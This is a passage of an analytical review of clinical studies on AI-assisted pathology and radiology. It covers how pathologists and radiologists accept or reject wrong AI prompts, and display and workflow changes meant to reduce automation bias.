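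Pathologists probably missed more tumour by overlooking the app's correct marks than by relying on it when it left a metastasis unmarked. The app marked 18 of the 25 metastases in its group, but the pathologists found only 15, so they failed to act on at least three correct marks. They found at most three of the seven metastases that the app left unmarked. Six of those seven were isolated tumour cells, which the unassisted pathologists never found, so there is no sign that the missing marks caused pathologists to miss more metastases.

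The trial could not detect healthy nodes reported as positive because of a false AI mark, since the laboratory didn't perform IHC once a pathologist had reported tumour. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues consider extra false positives highly unlikely. But specificity fell with AI in the stomach cancer reader study, so it would have been worth checking.

### Prostate biopsies in Utrecht

The sister trial, CONFIDENT-P, tested Paige Prostate Detect on biopsies from 82 patients at the same hospital, again switching between reading with and without AI every two weeks. *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues, 2025) reports 45% less IHC use per patient with detected cancer when pathologists had AI assistance (ratio 0.55, interval 0.39 to 0.72).

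The AI may not account for all of the reduction in IHC stains. Control pathologists read the ordinary stain together with IHC, while those with AI read the ordinary stain first and requested IHC only if they needed it or saw no cancer. A laboratory that adopted the second routine without AI would presumably also use fewer IHC stains.

AI assistance did not save reading time. The median was 139 seconds per slide with AI and 112 without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.2). Pathologists felt confident or highly confident in 80% of diagnoses with AI and 56% without it, but confidence doesn't measure accuracy. Both trials aimed to show that AI would reduce the number of stains, according to their shared entry in ISRCTN, a public trial register. Neither was designed to test whether pathologists accept wrong prompts from the AI.

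### Three English hospitals

ARTICULATE PRO was a much larger study of Paige Prostate at three specialist hospitals of the National Health Service (NHS). *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,613 cases collected over about two years, 1,049 of them with AI. The hospitals began without AI, then used it as a second reader, and finally let pathologists see its output from the start.

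The second-reader phase gives the most direct comparison, because pathologists locked their own diagnosis before opening the AI's output. If the two disagreed in a way that could matter, the pathologist had to ask a colleague or order IHC. The diagnosis or grade changed in 21 of 386 cases (5.4%), and local panels judged that five of the changes could have affected treatment or monitoring.

According to the paper's case-by-case table, 19 of these changes concerned the grade, but only nine of those ended at the grade the AI had proposed. In the other ten, the final grade was neither the pathologist's nor the AI's. In two of these, the pathologist had chosen grade group 3 and the AI grade group 4, and the second opinion led to grade group 2.

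The AI, then, contributed mainly by prompting second opinions, in 158 of the 386 cases (41%). Second opinions on that many randomly chosen cases would probably also change some grades, since specialists often disagree about them. The study had no comparison group that received second opinions without AI, so the 5.4% can't be credited to the AI alone. No independent panel checked whether the new grades were better.

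One of the two other changes involved a small cancer that the pathologist had planned to report as benign. The pathologist had noticed the spot and considered ordering IHC, but held off because the AI's opinion was still to come. Without the AI, that patient might well have had the stain anyway, so the case is less clearly a success for the AI than it looks.

### Better reports or faster ones

The speed figures come from comparing the period without AI with the final phase, in which pathologists saw the AI's output from the start. The paper identifies the hospitals only by letter.

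| Without AI → with AI | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean hours from laboratory to report | 163.4 → 130.6 | 134.4 → 140.1 | 302.7 → 274.3 |
| Cases with IHC | 38.9% → 24.1% | 25.7% → 14.0% | 40.0% → 20.7% |
| Cases reported as benign | 17.8% → 19.6% | 25.7% → 21.7% | 34.4% → 23.4% |

IHC use fell significantly at all three hospitals, but only Hospital A had a statistically significant reduction in turnaround time, of about 30 hours after adjustment. The phases took place at different times, so other changes could have contributed, although Browning and colleagues know of no major ones at the hospitals.

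The changed diagnoses and the shorter turnaround came from different ways of working. In the final phase, pathologists did not have to seek a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Hospital C had planned to run the second-reader phase in full, but stopped after 11 cases because the data entry and compulsory second looks took too long. Browning and colleagues estimate that AI could improve the reports of 3,000 to 5,000 British patients a year. If this required a second look at 41% of the 70,000 to 100,000 biopsies, it would mean 29,000 to 41,000 extra opinions or stains in a country short of pathologists.

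### Accepted errors leave no record

ARTICULATE PRO recorded AI errors only when the pathologist rejected them. The reference diagnosis was the final report, written by a pathologist who had seen the AI's output, so an AI error that the pathologist accepted counted as a correct answer.

The AI's output contradicted the final report in 33 of 386 cases (8.5%) in the second-reader phase and in 19 of 604 (3.1%) in the final phase. Browning and colleagues mention the small number of benign cases and the vagueness of the category for tissue that is suspicious but not conclusively cancer. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall this large. Some of it may have come from pathologists agreeing with the AI more readily when they saw its opinion first, which could make the AI look better just when they rely on it more.

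If pathologists had often accepted the AI's false alarms, the share of benign reports should have fallen. At Hospital A it rose slightly. At Hospital C it fell by 11 percentage points, which the paper reports as not significant (p = 0.14). Two of the four pathologists there had been replaced by then, and the case mix may also have changed. These figures suggest that pathologists did not accept false alarms on a large scale, but a handful of accepted errors would not show up in them.

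Suspicious areas that the AI fails to mark are a greater worry. At the end of the study, all eight pathologists who answered a survey agreed that the AI did not generally miss suspicious spots, and as a group they ranked its support for a benign diagnosis as its most useful function. Yet in the second-reader phase, 11 of the 54 cases without a mark were not benign. Nine were in the vague category, which the AI had not been trained to recognise separately, and two were cancers. The pathologists had already read these slides unaided, but in the final phase they no longer had the protection of that first reading.

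The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) presents the results as new evidence that hospitals can use AI safely. According to the study's ISRCTN entry, patients faced no risk, partly because pathologists were free to disagree with the software, but it is disputed whether they do so when they should. Browning and colleagues are more careful, and warn that cancers could go undetected if pathologists rely too much on the software and stop examining all the tissue. Paige helped design the study and write the paper but did not take part in the analysis.

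### A month of bowel slides in Shanghai

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Development and external validation of a transfer learning-based system*, used a case mix close to that of routine practice without affecting patients. They took 1,418 bowel slides from consecutive patients treated in one month, 164 of them with cancer, and scanned them about a year later. Four pathologists marked cancer in half-millimetre squares, first alone and then after seeing the AI's marks.

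Average sensitivity per square rose only from 81.80% to 82.86%. The AI had marked 90.25% of the cancerous squares, so the pathologists ignored many correct marks. This matters less once a slide clearly shows cancer, because another cancerous square then rarely changes the report. Sensitivity per slide rose from 92.99% to 94.82%, or about 12 more correct readings out of 656, which could be due to chance.

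The pathologists' changes to individual squares were mostly for the better:

| | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Squares with cancer | 3,169 | 158 |
| Squares without cancer | 1,596 | 574 |

One junior pathologist made 143 of the 158 wrong changes on cancerous squares and 397 of the 574 on healthy ones. Another junior made 51 wrong changes on healthy squares and only 15 right ones. A department that looked only at its average would not notice that one colleague was much easier to mislead than the rest.

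The pathologists resisted the AI's false alarms well. It wrongly marked at least one square on 398 of the 1,254 slides without cancer, yet their specificity per slide stayed at about 99.3%. No pathologist abandoned a correct whole-slide diagnosis of cancer. But the AI missed the cancer on only one slide, which every pathologist had diagnosed correctly before seeing its output, so the study provides almost no evidence about omission errors. Yuan and colleagues did not measure reading time.

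### Where the saved time goes

None of these studies reports whether pathologists took on more cases once AI had saved them time, so it is unclear whether the time saved relieves pressure or is filled with more work.

The time saved may be too small to change a caseload much. Saving 2 minutes 23 seconds on each of the Utrecht trial's 190 specimens would free about 14 minutes a week across the whole department. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues acknowledge that saving a few minutes does not immediately lower costs, though they expect a lighter workload eventually.

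In prostate work, ordering fewer immunohistochemistry (IHC) stains could save more time than reading faster. An audit in *Artificial intelligence for advance requesting of immunohistochemistry in diagnostically uncertain prostate biopsies* found that cases took an average of 17.9 minutes without an IHC request and 33.4 minutes with one. At Hospital A, which handles about 1,000 prostate cases a year, a fall of 15 percentage points in IHC requests would save pathologists at most about 38 hours a year, and probably less, because the cases that need IHC tend to be harder anyway.

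Most of the 163-hour turnaround at Hospital A was waiting time, so cutting 30 hours gets the patient an earlier answer but does not free 30 hours of the pathologist's time. Turnaround did not improve at Hospital B. Browning and colleagues think this may be because a second pathologist routinely reads every case there and the reports come out in time for the meeting at which doctors discuss treatment. Any minutes saved on reading would have gone into other work, but nobody recorded what that work was.

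### Safeguards and hidden misses

Supporters can fairly argue that reader studies exaggerate the danger to patients, because when a pathologist in an experiment accepts a wrong prompt, there is usually no later check to catch the mistake. In Utrecht, as far as anyone could tell, IHC caught all ten metastases that pathologists with AI had missed in the ordinary stain. In England, colleagues reviewed doubtful cases, and urologists and cancer specialists discussed the results before treatment.

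But AI can also lead pathologists to use these safeguards less. IHC requests in ARTICULATE PRO fell by between a third and a half, more than the 21% in earlier work on assisted grading that *Reducing the workload of medical diagnosis through artificial intelligence* cites. Browning and colleagues attribute the fall to greater certainty. Omitting a stain is a saving if the AI is right, but the stain might have exposed an error if the AI is wrong. Nobody performed the omitted stains to find out how often this happened. Only one of the eight surveyed pathologists agreed that AI might reduce requests, so most of them may not have noticed that they were ordering fewer.

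Van Dooijeweert and colleagues go further and propose stopping IHC on nodes that look clear with AI, except in patients who had treatment such as chemotherapy before surgery. Isolated tumour cells rarely affect treatment in the other patients, and the change would save €7,500 to €12,500 per 100 specimens. They argue that the app missed only one micrometastasis, which was in burnt tissue, but accept that it could occasionally miss others in a larger series.

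This decision should depend on how pathologists perform with the app, rather than how the app performs on its own. Pathologists using it missed two of ten micrometastases, including one that the app had outlined. Under the proposed policy, both would have gone unreported unless the patients had received earlier treatment. The sample is too small for a reliable estimate, but these misses are a reason to keep the IHC stain for longer. IHC is imperfect too, because even with both stains the laboratory examines only about a tenth of the tissue in each block.

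Critics have a strong point about laboratories that don't stain every clear case. In the Utrecht group without AI, 15 of the 71 specimens that looked clear in the ordinary stain contained tumour, though seven of those had only isolated tumour cells. Without IHC, the pathologists could not have known. Even if a prostate cancer missed on biopsy came to light years later, a doctor might reasonably assume that the needle had passed beside the tumour, and never ask for another look at the old slide.

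Breast screening researchers have a better way of finding misses, which is to count interval cancers, those that appear between a clear mammogram and the next scheduled one. *Emerging Approaches in Breast Cancer* describes a randomised trial in which AI-supported screening did no worse than standard double reading on this measure. Pathologists could likewise follow patients with clear reports, but it would take years. *Artificial intelligence in genitourinary pathology* lists the lack of randomised or controlled trials on patient outcomes among the obstacles to using AI in that field.

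Even a hospital that stains every clear case learns little about how pathologists respond to AI errors, because those errors are rare. In CONFIDENT-B, the AI failed to mark one micrometastasis in 190 specimens over 32 weeks. At that rate, the hospital would need about 11,000 specimens, collected over 36 years, to find the 59 independent cases needed to show that pathologists overlook fewer than one in twenty unmarked micrometastases.

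## Changes to display and workflow that may help pathologists reject wrong prompts

Any check against automation bias takes time, and saving time is half of the case for AI assistance. In lymph node work, assistance saves between a fifth and a third of reading time. A remedy that made each assisted reading 25% longer would cancel a saving of a fifth, and one that made it 50% longer would cancel a saving of a third. The laboratory might still gain in accuracy, but not in speed. Few researchers have tested remedies on pathologists, so much of the evidence comes from radiology.

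### Majority votes

A wrong prompt that misleads one pathologist may not mislead the next. If it misleads each reader a quarter of the time, independently of the others, it will mislead a majority of three readers about 16% of the time. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*, tested majority voting with 18 pathologists, ten residents and four medical students. The participants looked for mitoses (dividing cells) in 48 images of meningiomas, tumours of the membranes around the brain. Three doctors had used an extra stain to establish that the images contained 88 mitoses.

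Participants searched the images alone and then, after a three-month washout, with an AI that drew boxes around suspected mitoses. They never conferred. Gu and colleagues formed the votes afterwards by drawing random groups and keeping every cell that more than half of a group had marked. They measured reliance in two ways:

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all right answers that met wrong advice}}$$

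$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong answers that met right advice}}$$

The first figure is how often a reader who is right keeps their answer when the AI is wrong. The tumour cell experiment lacks this figure. The table also gives precision, the share of marked cells that really were mitoses.

| | One reader with AI | Vote of three | Vote of five | Vote of nine | AI alone |
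|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative self-reliance | 0.735 | 0.964 | 0.968 | 0.967 | – |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.779 | 0.852 | 0.866 | 0.878 | – |
| Precision | 0.824 | 0.902 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.961 |
| Sensitivity | 0.817 | 0.843 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.841 |

When the AI was wrong, single readers abandoned 26.5% of their correct answers, close to the minimum of nearly a third in the lung study. Groups of three abandoned 3.6%, and larger groups did hardly any better.

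Voting alone can't easily explain such a large improvement. If three readers each keep 73.5% of their right answers, independently of one another, the majority keeps about 83%, not the observed 96%. The rest of the improvement probably comes from how the measure is defined. A group's first answer is also a vote, so the answers it initially gets right tend to be the obvious ones, which readers are less likely to abandon.

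The gains in accuracy are less certain than the gains in reliance. Groups of five readers were significantly more precise than single readers, but groups of three were not (p = 0.715), and no group size was significantly more sensitive. These tests also overstate the evidence, because Gu and colleagues drew 100 groups of each size from the same 29 people and treated the overlapping groups as independent. Participants had received a report of their mistakes after the first round, so some corrections credited to the AI may reflect learning.

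Voting takes much more reading time. Participants took an average of 25 minutes 25 seconds each to search the images alone and 23 minutes 9 seconds with the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Three assisted readers therefore need about 69 minutes in total, or 2.7 times as long as one unassisted reader, not counting time spent coordinating them. A laboratory could reduce this by calling in the third reader only when the first two disagree, but every case would still need two readings.

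Gu and colleagues suggest varying the size of the group, with as few as three readers for cases where both the AI and the pathologists are confident and more for doubtful ones. A busy laboratory would probably have to keep votes for the doubtful cases alone. If assistance cuts reading time by a share $s$, and a share $f$ of cases get two extra assisted readings, the total time stays within the unassisted total as long as

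$$(1-s)(1+2f) \leq 1.$$

If AI cut reading time by a fifth, the laboratory would have time for votes on one case in eight, or one in four if it cut reading time by a third. The AI would also have to identify which cases need a vote, and a vote would not catch an error that nobody suspects.

Voting also does not help when a wrong prompt misleads most readers. In the stomach cancer study, so many readers misjudged the three misleading slides that almost any group of three would have reached the wrong answer by majority vote. An extra stain would have been a better check than two more readers looking at the same outline.

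### Own diagnosis first, AI second

A pathologist who makes a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output has to search the whole slide, and has an independent opinion to compare with the prompt. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output at once, while the other eight recorded their own answers before seeing it and could then revise them.

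Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, while those who gave their own answer first reported 65%. The gap was small for findings that needed urgent care (67% against 65%) and larger for the others (76% against 65%). Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into the critical findings. That would be reassuring, but this comparison was not part of the planned analysis.

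Diagnosing first made people less receptive to good advice as well as bad. On the findings for which the reference was most reliable, the two orders gave these accuracies:

| | AI visible at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Taken at face value, the results suggest that answering first lowers accuracy by two points when the AI is right and raises it by four when the AI is wrong. Answering first would therefore improve average accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of findings, and this AI was wrong on 6% overall. Both differences are uncertain because there were so few radiologists, and the calculation treats all errors as equally serious. But it shows how a remedy can help readers reject wrong advice without raising their average accuracy.

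The radiologists who answered first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of 10,560 answers and revised only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's flags. The pathologists in the stomach biopsy study were also reluctant to revise their answers. Earlier research cited by Fogliato and colleagues suggests that people find it hard to reverse a decision and regret reversals more, even when the outcome is better.

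Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, which Fogliato and colleagues found surprising. The averages are too uncertain to show that the extra step adds no time. Their standard errors of 22 and 36 seconds are compatible with a true difference of more than a minute in either direction. However, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide for chest radiologists, reports that several studies found reading with the AI visible was faster than using it second, with minimally poorer performance.

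Extra reading time is hard to avoid when a pathologist is searching for small tumours, because the outlines appear too late to shorten the search. Rules that require extra reviews can add more time. In the English prostate study by Browning and colleagues, the protocol required 142 of the 158 extra reviews, and pathologists chose the other 16. A hospital could reduce this work by requiring review only for disagreements that might change treatment.

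Psychologists use the term cognitive forcing for ways to make people think before they see an answer. In milder forms, the software waits before displaying its output or displays it only on request. Such delays reduced reliance on AI in earlier experiments but took time. In the mitosis study, where participants could switch the boxes on and off, eight of the 29 kept them off for more than three-quarters of the time and turned them on briefly for each image. These eight seem to have chosen to diagnose first, though it isn't clear that they resisted wrong boxes any better. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that future research test cognitive forcing as a remedy, particularly under time pressure.

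### Blame for disagreeing with the AI

A doctor may follow an AI's wrong advice because disagreeing feels risky. If the doctor overrules the AI and is wrong, the file will contain a record that the AI was right. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether removing that record would make doctors less likely to follow wrong advice.

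Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan for possible lung cancer. Half the patients had cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the researchers presented invented results as an AI's, and 12 of these were wrong, with four cancers labelled normal and eight healthy patients labelled abnormal. Before each session, the researchers told the radiologists whether the hospital would keep or delete the AI's results. In the last session, a box also marked the suspicious area on every image labelled abnormal. The table covers only the images with wrong results.

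| | Cancers missed | Healthy patients sent for CT |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Results kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Results deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Results kept, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong results raised the share of missed cancers by at least 18 percentage points, and neither remedy fully offset this. The box lowered the share by 12 points (p = 0.04) and deletion lowered it by 6 (p = 0.13). Deletion also reduced unnecessary scans by 5.5 points (p = 0.03). The box reduced them by the same amount, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.19).

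These results all come from five radiologists, because Bernstein and colleagues excluded a sixth who had realized the cover story was false. Each radiologist read four missed cancers, making 20 readings in total, so the 12-point difference with the box amounts to two or three readings. The session with boxes also always came last, when the radiologists had already seen the images three times.

Boxes helped readers catch cancers the AI missed, which is odd because images it labelled normal had no box. The researchers suggest that boxes save effort on abnormal images and leave more attention for the others. The study doesn't settle whether marks draw a pathologist's eye away from unmarked tumour on the same slide, because each X-ray with cancer had only one lesion.

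Deleting the AI's results takes no reading time, but a laboratory that deletes them can't later find out how often its pathologists accepted wrong prompts, which is already hard to learn in routine practice. If the law allows, it could keep the results for quality control and leave them out of the patient's file. Some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*.

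Diagnosing first may also offer some legal protection. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint by some of the same researchers, 282 mock jurors read about a patient whose brain scan an AI had correctly flagged as abnormal. The radiologist saw no bleeding, doctors gave the patient a blood thinner, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result visible, and in the other, once before seeing the result and again afterwards.

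Jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care in 106 of 142 cases (74.7%) when the radiologist read once and in 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist read twice. The finished paper, *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims*, appeared in Nature Health in March 2026. Penn State wrote in *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that jurors were "almost 50% more likely" to side against the radiologist who read once, but 74.7% is 41% higher than 52.9%.

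The jurors judged a doctor who rejected a correct prompt, so the experiment tested the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. Lowering that penalty could also make doctors more willing to reject wrong prompts, but nobody measured whether it does. More than half of the jurors still blamed the radiologist who had read twice. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, points out that it is also unknown whether a second reading would protect a doctor when the AI misses the abnormality. The two versions differed both in the number of readings and in whether the first reading came before the AI prompt, and either difference could have swayed the jurors.

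The experiment did not measure reading time either. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, the researchers expect a second reading to take longer and, in theory, to reduce anchoring and automation bias. In earlier work described by Penn State, the team found that jurors also blamed radiologists less when they learned the AI's error rate, a remedy that takes none of the radiologist's time.

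The legal pressure may differ between countries. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, cite American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting an AI's advice. They note that court-appointed experts determine liability in some other legal systems. A pathologist who knows how often the AI is wrong might judge a colleague's disagreement with it differently than a juror would.

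### Warnings, explanations and confidence levels

Telling pathologists about an AI takes little effort, but the evidence that it helps is poor. Information about the algorithm made no significant difference in the experiment by Meyer and colleagues, but that experiment contained no wrong advice to reject. In the mitosis study, a highlighted message reminded participants to rely on their own judgment throughout the assisted round, yet single readers still gave up more than a quarter of their right answers after wrong advice. The study had no comparison group without the message, so it can't show whether the warning helped a little or not at all.

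Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to enable the people overseeing it to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the system's output. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports new start dates of December 2027 and August 2028 for the high-risk duties. The later date should apply to AI in medical devices.

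An explanation could do more than a warning by letting the pathologist spot a bad prompt quickly, but only if it is easier to check than the tissue. Participants in the mitosis study could right-click on any box to open a card with a heatmap, a confidence score, the likely phase of cell division and ten similar cells from a database. They opened the card for an average of 14.5% of the AI's suggestions and closed it after about four seconds. Fourteen of the 29 participants never opened one. Gu and colleagues think time pressure is the likely reason.

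Explanations that are always visible avoid this problem but may make people trust the AI more, whether or not its advice is correct. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that the example cells on their readers' screens may have increased reliance on the AI, but did not test a version without them.

Confidence levels take only a moment to read. The low-confidence tags in the larynx study did not stop less experienced pathologists from following the AI, though nobody tested how they would have done without the tags. The dog X-rays provide a sharper test of what people respond to. The software displayed a confidence percentage for every finding and added a red triangle at 60% or above. Findings just below and just above this line differed little in the AI's confidence, yet radiologists who saw the output at once treated them very differently:

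| AI's confidence | Triangle | Reported, AI visible at once | Reported, own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–59% | No | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% | Yes | 48% | 40% |

Some increase is natural, because findings above the line were slightly more likely to be real. But after allowing for the confidence percentage, Fogliato and colleagues estimated a jump of 24 points at the line when radiologists saw the AI from the start, compared with 11 when they answered first. The coloured symbol evidently influenced radiologists more than the number next to it. Software that outlines tumour with hard thresholds could have the same effect, so a graded display is worth testing. It would add little reading time, but might give pathologists more faint marks to check.

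### Planted errors and daily limits

A laboratory could also test its pathologists with planted AI errors. It would slip archived slides with known tumours into the daily queue, remove the AI's marks, and tell the pathologist afterwards about any miss. This would give pathologists practice with errors that a good AI rarely makes, and let the laboratory collect the missing figures on how they respond.

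With one planted slide a week, a laboratory would have 59 unmarked micrometastases in little more than a year, instead of the 36 years needed at Utrecht's natural rate. At two minutes each, they would take only about two hours to read, but preparing the slides and keeping them out of real patients' reports would take longer.

None of the pathology studies discussed so far tried this, so it remains a proposal. The nearest evidence is from breast imaging. Evans and colleagues planted test mammograms in a working clinic, which suggests that the method is feasible. However, fake targets increased false alarms in the simulated screening task. One slide a week would probably have a much weaker effect, but a laboratory should count extra stains and false positives as well as tumours found.

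Another proposal is to limit the number of slides a pathologist reads each day. This would address workload pressure directly by leaving more time for each prompt. Limits already exist in cytology, but neither the cervical screening trial nor the pathology reader studies compared different daily totals. If AI makes each slide a quarter faster to read and the laboratory keeps the daily number of slides the same, all of the saved time is available for checking and none for reducing the backlog. A limit between the old number and the new maximum would divide the saved time between checking and the backlog, but there is no evidence on where to set it.

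### Dividing cases between AI and pathologists

Software can also decide who reads each case. In an approach called learning to defer, a model either answers a case itself or passes it to a human expert. *No Need for Learning to Defer? (2025)* describes a version by Nguyen and colleagues that limits each expert's workload when allocating cases, because tired and overworked experts make mistakes. Pathologists can't accept wrong advice on a case if they receive it without a suggested answer. However, no pathologist can catch the software's errors on the cases it answers itself.

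In breast screening, two people normally read each mammogram and a further review settles disagreements. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used past cases to estimate what would happen under a compromise in which AI replaced one of the two readers. The remaining reader's opinion was already on record, so the AI could not have influenced it.

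The number of ordinary readings fell by 46.4%, while reviews of disagreements rose by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Judging by their totals, the researchers appear to have counted each review as five ordinary readings, which gives a 32.1% fall in total reader time. The detection rate rose from about 8.6 to 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women, but the arrangement missed 40 cancers that two human readers had found, 35 of them high-risk.

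This result is the most promising of these remedies for saving time, but it is an estimate from past cases, and the saving comes from dropping a second human reading, which most pathology slides don't get. A pathology laboratory could still hide the AI's opinion from the pathologist and send cases where the two disagree to a colleague, but the pathologist would have to search every slide unaided, and each review by a colleague would add work.
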